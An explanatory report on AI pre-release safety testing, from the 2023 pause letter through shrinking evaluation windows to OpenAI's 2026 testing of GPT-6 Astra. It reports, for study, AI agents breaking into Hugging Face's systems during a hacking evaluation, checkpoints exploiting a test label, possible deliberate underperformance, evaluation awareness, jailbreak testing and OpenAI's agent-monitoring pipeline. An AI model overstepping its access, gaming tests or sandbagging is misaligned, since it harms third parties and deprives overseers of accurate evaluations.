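# Safety testing before release and the case for pausing AI development

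## Pause proposals and how laboratories first answered them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The companies that build these models, called laboratories or developers, test them for dangerous and unwanted behaviour before people outside the company can use them. This testing is called pre-release evaluation. A pause is a halt to training models above a stated capability, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Developers have often answered calls for a pause by pointing to the time they already spend on pre-release evaluation. An early example came in the spring of 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed a proposal for a six-month halt. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, replied that it had just spent more than six months making its latest model safer.

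### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to this quickly.

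During the halt, laboratories and independent experts were to write a common set of safety protocols for designing and building advanced AI. Outsiders would audit the protocols, and the signatories wanted any system that followed them to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted lawmakers to create new regulators, fund safety research, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

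The proposed pause was narrower than the word may suggest. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause excluded AI research in general and systems already on the market. FLI expected it to affect only a very small pool of developers. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", FLI proposed compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, as a good stand-in for capability, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. It admitted that the work it wanted done would take longer than six months. But it argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that a public commitment by every laboratory at once would relieve the competitive pressure that kept companies training larger models even if they would have liked to stop. FLI cited research on recombinant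 DNA as a precedent. Scientists in that field had halted experiments over possible hazards and then, at the Asilomar conference of 1975, agreed on rules for doing the research safely.

By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

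FLI wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) noted. People outside OpenAI were also guessing about whether GPT-5 was in training. An early draft of the letter said it was, an error that FLI corrected, as Wired reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. Analysts at Morgan Stanley had made the same claim in February, based on sales figures for Nvidia's graphics cards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

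### OpenAI's answer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the letter was "preaching to the choir" and said the company had spent more than six months on safety tests of GPT-4 before launching it. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave Wired the same figure and added that the company was not training GPT-5.

A fuller answer came on 5 April, in OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). The statement did not mention the letter. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), it appeared only hours after President Biden had called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products, so OpenAI may have been answering him as well. Still, the company twice brought up the six months it had spent on GPT-4's safety after training. It first cited them as an example of its care, saying that people across the company had worked to make the model safer and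 "more aligned", meaning closer in its behaviour to what people intend. It later conceded that future models might need longer, and that policymakers and developers would have to govern AI globally "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". It also wrote that regulation was needed to make sure that developers adopted rigorous safety evaluations.

Two points in OpenAI's statement count against a halt in training, though the company did not present them that way. The first was that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Testers cannot foresee every use and abuse of a model, so OpenAI preferred to release its systems to a gradually widening group and correct problems as they appeared. The second was that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, which follow instructions better and are easier to steer.

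Neither point fully addresses the concern behind the letter. Learning from use works when mistakes are small enough to correct afterwards, but the signatories feared models whose mistakes might be too large to correct. A six-month halt would also have left GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, available for safety research throughout.

Altman answered the letter on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with parts of it and accepted that safety standards had to rise with capability, but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023). He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the signatories had left out. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which gave GPT-4 access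 to the internet and more ability to work with code. His objection is fair, because a developer can make a finished model more capable without starting a new training run, and a pause on training would not prevent that.

The two sides were closer in principle than the exchange suggests. OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published before the letter, that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the compute behind new models. FLI quoted that passage and replied: "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had also favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. So they disagreed over whether the time for limits on training had come, and the six months spent on GPT-4 had little bearing on that question.

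### Two periods of six months

Because both periods lasted six months, OpenAI's reply sounded more complete than it was. OpenAI kept GPT-4 from the public for six months after training it, while it worked on the model, and that period ended before FLI published its letter. During that time OpenAI could still prepare a successor, and its competitors were not bound by the delay. FLI's pause would have come before the next models were trained. No laboratory would have trained anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and the time would have gone into writing rules for all of them.

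OpenAI also used the period before GPT-4's release to improve the system as well as test it. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, available in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman described the work as "evaluating, testing, and improving" the system. Outside experts looked for inaccurate answers, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help weapons spread. OpenAI adjusted the model using people's feedback on its responses and taught it to refuse harmful requests. By Altman's figures, GPT-4 then refused to produce disallowed content more than 99% of the time. Such work can make a product more suitable for sale without settling whether anyone should build a more powerful one.

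Yet OpenAI, by its own account, came close to doing what FLI had asked. Altman told his MIT audience that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June, according to The Decoder, he said "we are nowhere close to it". If his Senate statement was accurate, OpenAI had no plan to train GPT-5 before mid-November, after the letter's minimum six-month pause would have ended in September.

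But one company's schedule fell short of the pause FLI had asked for. Outsiders had only Altman's word for that schedule, and Google was meanwhile developing its own next model, Gemini. OpenAI also continued its research into later systems. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that results first gave his team confidence in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. FLI had exempted research, so this project would not obviously have broken the pause. But it shows how much a developer can do towards its next generation of models before it begins a large training run.

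### Training, internal deployment and release

A developer can hold a model back during training, before internal deployment or before release. Altman's phrase "where we need the pause" points to this distinction, which both sides left vague in 2023.

Training gives a model its abilities. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, they shape how it responds, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. OpenAI's slides of October 2023, on the website of the Department of Energy (2023), list evaluations as part of post-training, so the boundary between training and testing is loose here. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model for its own work, often before release. Release is when people outside the company gain access.

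GPT-4 went through all of this. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results, that it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August" of 2022 to prepare a safer launch. Once training was finished, OpenAI's staff could use the model before the public had access. Altman said in his Senate testimony that OpenAI uses its newest models internally to spot unsafe content, which reduces human moderators' exposure to it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers who build on its models, and in April it hoped to extend access further.

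OpenAI delayed GPT-4's release, and Altman defended that delay, while FLI wanted to delay training. A halt to training in the first half of 2022 would have left GPT-4 unfinished. Neither side proposed delaying internal deployment, although a model can write code and handle a company's data long before its release. Such a delay would have let OpenAI complete GPT-4 but kept its staff from relying on it until testers had finished.

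Several terms describe the work done during a delay. While a model trains, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular moments, and can test them before training ends. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. Embedded evaluators are external evaluators who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

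Any test is harder to interpret if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. A developer may also choose a staged release, opening the model to successively wider groups with a check at each step. Or it may observe a waiting period, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for a stated purpose, such as internal work or sale.

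### After the letter

The letter did not bring about a pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to, and that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from halting their work. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that developers need a licence to deploy powerful systems, and that they prove those systems safe to get one. This request was much closer to OpenAI's preference for caution before release, but an outside authority would decide when the delay ended.

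In December 2023 OpenAI published its own written rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It was an early safety framework, a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Altman had supported making evaluation a legal duty, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

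By late 2026 the dispute had returned to training and to pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capability without halting it. For a time in August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. That same month, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

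## How long models are tested before release

The six months of testing that OpenAI cited in 2023 is far longer than the times reported for most models since. Outside testers in 2025 and 2026 often had about a week with a model before its release, and sometimes less. Testing times fell, but it is hard to say by how much because the people who reported these figures used different start and end points.

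### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-known early delay was for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce false news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, about nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. Much of what OpenAI learned came after a version of GPT-2 was public, so the delay was not equivalent to nine months of testing before any release.

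With GPT-4, the entire delay came before release. By OpenAI's dates, it lasted a little over seven months, including time spent improving the model. An unnamed person who had tested GPT-4 later told the Financial Times that testers did not find some dangerous capabilities until two months into the work. This is a single account with few details, but if it is right, a team with only a week to test would probably have missed those capabilities, at least with the methods of 2022.

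The next model to cause a dispute was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post cited unnamed people familiar with the work who said OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had promised these tests in its Preparedness Framework a few months before the launch. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

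OpenAI gave a quite different account of GPT-4o in the system card it published that August. It wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked with successive versions of the model from early March until late June, which would mean they started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. The two accounts can both be true, because the Post was describing one set of evaluations, while OpenAI was describing red-teaming on any version of the model, including versions it had already launched.

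### "Just days" with o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, based on conversations with eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's newest models, compared with months previously. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week, had less than a week. The sources thought the tests had become less thorough because of pressure to release models quickly. A former employee also objected that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints rather than the models it released.

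OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. It maintained that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the models it released. Since then, the main dispute between OpenAI and its critics has been whether shorter testing is worse.

### Outside testers in 2025 and 2026

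Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given outside evaluators little time. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed reports published by developers and evaluators. They found that outside evaluators had only one week of access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. In a note, they add that Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

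The most exact dates come from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio had two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight calendar days, six of them weekdays. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received less time than agreed, "4 business days (6 calendar days)", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

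These two figures are unusually easy to compare because the same tester assessed models from the same developer only months apart. The testing window shrank slightly, but it was already short, and two assessments are too few to show a trend.

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. "We are currently not giving it enough time," he said, and he expected the problem to get worse. Evaluators may have even less time for the testing itself, since they may need part of the notice period to assemble staff and prepare tests.

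| Model | Date | Time | Who tested | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | About nine months, from first partial release to full release | OpenAI and outside researchers | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | More than six months, including improvements | OpenAI and outside experts | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | Launched May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk evaluations | OpenAI | Unnamed people, in the Washington Post |
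| GPT-4o | Launched May 2024 | Early March to late June, partly after launch | More than 100 outside red-teamers | OpenAI |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Testers of OpenAI's models | Unnamed people, in the Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Released May 2025 | One week | Outside evaluators | Charnock and colleagues, from Anthropic's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Released September 2025 | Less than a week | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Charnock and colleagues, from Anthropic's report |
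| GPT-5.5 | Tested April 2026 | Eight calendar days | SecureBio | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | Four business days, after an agreement for five | SecureBio | SecureBio, quoted by NPR |
| Models in general | 2026 | Often 10 to 14 days' notice | Outside evaluators | Palisade Research, quoted by NPR |

### What the clock counts

The rows for GPT-2 and GPT-4 show the developer's whole delay before release, while most of the later rows show how long outsiders had access. Developers' own staff can test a model for much longer than that. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies are building internal evaluation systems for use throughout development, so that they don't have to rely on a final assessment before launch. The four days listed for SecureBio are the time one outside team had to form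 its own view of Astra's biological capabilities, and OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

Any figure for testing time also depends on which version of the model the count starts from. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period and notes that it could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to represent the deployed version. Until recently, external testers often worked on the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Counting from the final checkpoint gives a short testing time, even if the developer has been testing earlier checkpoints for months.

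Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the model they test may differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the Alignment Research Center, one of its outside testers, never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to what the centre was testing. This problem is greater for longer assessments. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a window of 20 business days that the evaluators' version is no longer close enough to the released one.

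One compromise is to start testing before the developer has finished the model, then report on a version close to the final one. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model before Astra, and had several checkpoints during its assessment. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the checkpoint that SecureBio understood to be representative of the launch version, and for a variant of that checkpoint that lacked the usual refusals.

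Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, because several teams can work at once. While SecureBio tested Astra in biology, other outsiders tested it in other fields. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes three sets of hacking tests, one of which contained 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular credited OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it could conduct, so SecureBio's experience may not have been typical of Astra's testers. If five teams test a model during the same week, the developer's schedule lengthens by a week and the model gets five team-weeks of testing, but no team has more than a week to follow up on anything odd.

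The length of testing also depends on whether it includes the time developers spend fixing the problems they find. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks" while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and against actions the model had no authority to take. GPT-4's seven months included similar work, so the closest comparison is with all of OpenAI's safety work on Astra, including those weeks. Comparing the seven months with SecureBio's four days exaggerates how far testing times have fallen.

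Some testing continues after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio assessed the model's biology safeguards only after that. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. Because access was still limited, OpenAI could in principle act on this result before opening the model to more people.

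### The case for 20 business days

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for outside evaluators, states in its AEF-1 standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, NPR reports. The standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, also includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version dated December 2025. SecureBio made its Astra disclosure under AEF-1, and its four days of testing were a fifth of the 20 days.

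According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

AEF-1 is also voluntary and cannot make a developer give testers more time, but it does put shortfalls on record. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, promises in its published principles to disclose how long it had access to a model and, if that access was insufficient, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. Without such a commitment, outsiders would often have to rely on the developer's account or on leaks to the press, as they did for GPT-4o and o3.

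Charnock and colleagues explain why giving evaluators 20 days might be worthwhile. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, evaluators can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and use existing red-teaming methods, but they usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one to a new model, build the software that lets a model show its full ability at a task, or repeat a test that went wrong. A poor score may then mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that the testers did not have time to bring it out. More time also reduces false alarms, because testers can check an alarming result before they report it.

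The argument is plausible and fits the story about GPT-4, but it is based on what testers can do in a given time, not on a count of how many faults each additional week reveals. It doesn't justify choosing 20 days over 15 or 40. It also assumes that staff numbers stay the same, so that a longer window means more expert hours, but a large team might do better in a week than two people in a month.

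Longer testing windows also place demands on developers, who have to assign staff to oversee the work and may have to postpone a release. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of frontier developers, calls for outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose" and carried out where appropriate. By that standard, a small update would need less time than a model with major new abilities, and a single minimum for all models would make little sense. This is reasonable for small updates, but it does not explain the short testing time for Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, which the company had placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

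### Does automation make up for lost time?

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated tests take less time than manual ones. This is clearly true to some extent, because once someone has written the questions and a way of marking the answers, a computer can put them to each new model in hours or days, as many times as the tester likes. For Astra, OpenAI used regression testing, which repeats attacks that worked in earlier tests to check that they no longer do. It also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which software looks for fresh ways past the model's safeguards.

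Automated testing let SecureBio, a small organization, test GPT-5.5 extensively in a week. It ran one of its tests, a set of 322 questions on practical virology, in full at least ten times, collecting more than 3,000 answers. It also ran three other question sets and a range of longer tasks. Three experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. Doing the automated work by hand would have been very hard, even with more staff.

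Testers say that running the tests is only part of the work. In several of the longer tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a refusal followed by part of the solution. An automatic count of refusals would have recorded these responses as safe. SecureBio found the problem by comparing scores with refusals and reading the responses, and its experts saw the same pattern in their conversations with the model. However, SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's safeguards, and said it was uncertain how robust they were.

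Some problems also take time to appear. annawang argues that more capable models have faults that are harder to bring out in a short period, such as those involving many copies of a model working together, long tasks or memory that builds up over time. Running more tests in parallel does not help much if each test has to last for days. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, which like OpenAI has an interest in fast testing, argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

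Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that test results vary more for a system with tools than for a single model, and more still for a system with several agents. Testers can deal with some of this variation by repeating the test, and automation saves time on each run. But tests are also getting longer and more complicated, and the extra runs may use up the time saved.

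Automation is therefore a good reason to spend less time testing for dangers that testers already know how to measure, but a weaker reason to spend less time looking for things a new model may do that nobody has written a test for. The report about GPT-4 would help settle this if anyone knew which capabilities took two months to find. If testers have since written automated tests for them, a team today might find them on the first day, but the next unexpected capability could still take two months.

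The short windows may also reflect the companies' power over evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. SecureBio's experience with Astra partly supports him. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, which it would have had less reason to do if automation had made five days enough. OpenAI's own efficiency also does not explain why the five days became four.

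Developers have allowed longer visits when the work was not tied to a particular launch. METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for a first group of embedded evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo Research, which had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the year before, is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study how OpenAI trains its models, tests them and uses them internally.

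## What is tested before release, stage by stage

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, mostly describes the tests OpenAI ran on it. Three earlier announcements cover the preceding weeks. OpenAI does not number its stages, and several overlapped. In rough order, it tested versions of Astra during training, checked the model's conduct before letting staff use it widely, measured its dangerous abilities, tried to break its safeguards and brought in outside testers. It then decided to release Astra, limited its most sensitive abilities to a few users at first, and continued to monitor it.

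### Capability, safeguards and alignment

Nearly all of these tests measure capability, safeguards or alignment. Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, so testers first remove as many of the model's restrictions as they can. Safeguard tests check whether a user of the finished product could access a dangerous ability. Alignment tests examine how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, for example whether it breaks a rule to finish a task.

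A model that refuses to answer a harmful biology question passes a safeguard test, but its refusal doesn't show capability testers how well it could have answered. Developers therefore often measure capability on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

### How a capability threshold works

The rules for Astra came from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

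In each area, OpenAI describes two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

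A test score can't directly settle whether a model fits such a description, so OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may fit it. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model fits the description, or ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. It also considers how sound the tests were. OpenAI treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get better performance from it.

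OpenAI can still release a model with a high score, but it must first add safeguards that it judges sufficient. The 2025 framework is stricter about Critical models. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of them until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, also points out. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. The company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it was working out what a Critical model required when it probably already had one.

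### Tests during training

OpenAI can choose a checkpoint for testing if it expects a model to pose a severe risk before release. The first Astra result to change the company's plans came in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities.

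Without waiting for proof that Astra was Critical, OpenAI tightened limits on the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. This is a sensible way to use an early test, since an unfinished model may still improve and a false alarm mostly causes delay.

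By then OpenAI had also learned that testing could do harm. That summer, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of those agents, but OpenAI changed how it trained and tested all its most capable models.

Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages on-call staff from the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing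 power used by the work it covers. The monitoring applies to all training by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has applied to every use of Astra with tools.

Testing checkpoints can also expose faults in the tests themselves. In one biology task, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked out that there was only one from a label in the test software. It retired the test, partly for that reason.

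### The check before internal use

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. After Astra passed, OpenAI restricted its use for a period before making it more broadly available inside the company.

This check is a change from 2023, when neither side of the pause debate proposed delaying internal deployment. But OpenAI has not published which tests made up the evaluation, what result counted as a pass, how long the restricted period lasted or who could approve an exception. OpenAI introduced the check partway through Astra's development, when some internal work with the model was already under way. It paused any work that did not meet the new rules until that work could comply.

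### Dangerous capabilities

For biology, OpenAI tested whether Astra could give useful help to a novice. It believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially skill that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI measured this with four sets of questions, which scientists also answered. For three of the sets, the threshold is the score that only about a fifth of those scientists beat. For the hands-on set, it is the score of their most common answers.

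| What the questions cover | Number | High threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

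Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper estimate of what Astra knows. On that basis, Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The adjustment changed the result for hands-on knowledge, where Astra refused so often that its raw score was well below the threshold. OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some adjusted scores mostly to its safety training, which had made Astra refuse more. It also thought two of the four test sets might have become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models from one another, and was considering retiring them.

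OpenAI tested Astra for Critical ability in biology with four harder prediction tasks, three of them new and based on unpublished experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. On one, predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction. On another, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the new thresholds were hard to set. It had based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, along with a statistical baseline in one case. Because the thresholds are partly a matter of opinion, the near miss on virus shells is less reassuring than the wider miss on protein function.

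The cyber tests had the largest consequences. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

One public benchmark uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used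 two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack in a laboratory. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but they could not offer it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the test browser lacked some of the protections in the official release and asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

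That was a cautious judgement. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and a few expert trials cannot literally show that. Irregular, which tested the model independently, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But if the Safety Advisory Group had waited for a model to meet every word of the definition, OpenAI would have been handling a Critical model with weaker controls in the meantime.

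In AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI found Astra below even the High threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test used 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the score that would have suggested High. In another test, it had to make a small language model train faster on a single chip. Astra beat Sol at this too, but OpenAI noted that success on such a small system does not show that a model can run training at the frontier.

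All these scores depend on the model trying its best. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately held back.

### Safeguards

Once OpenAI knew that Astra was dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, it had to find out whether the safeguards worked. The first is training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Separate classifiers scan conversations for dangerous content, and a second model reviews what they flag and can block the answer. OpenAI also restricts or bans accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

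The most quoted result concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's reported uncertainty gives ranges of about 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol, so the difference is much too large to be chance. The gap was wider on jailbreaks seeking the most severe biological help, where Astra refused 98.2% and Sol refused 10.3%.

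The comparison is still biased in Astra's favor because automated attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for Sol were expected. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognize one attacker's style, but the prompts were still aimed at older models. A second test partly addresses this problem by letting attackers read Astra's replies, change their approach and try again. The model succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt, and Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too.

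Both tests left out the classifiers and other protections around the model, so neither measures how likely a real user is to succeed. OpenAI tested the whole system separately, with regression tests, variations on known attacks and an automated search for new ones. For one part of this search, running Astra alone used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. The old attacks no longer produced working exploits, but the search found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

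The framework requires staff to choose a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. OpenAI published many of the measurements for Astra but not the minimum levels, so outsiders can see that 91.5% is better than 59% but not what figure would have delayed the release. Tighter safeguards can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, and Astra was slightly more likely than Sol to do so in OpenAI's biology tests.

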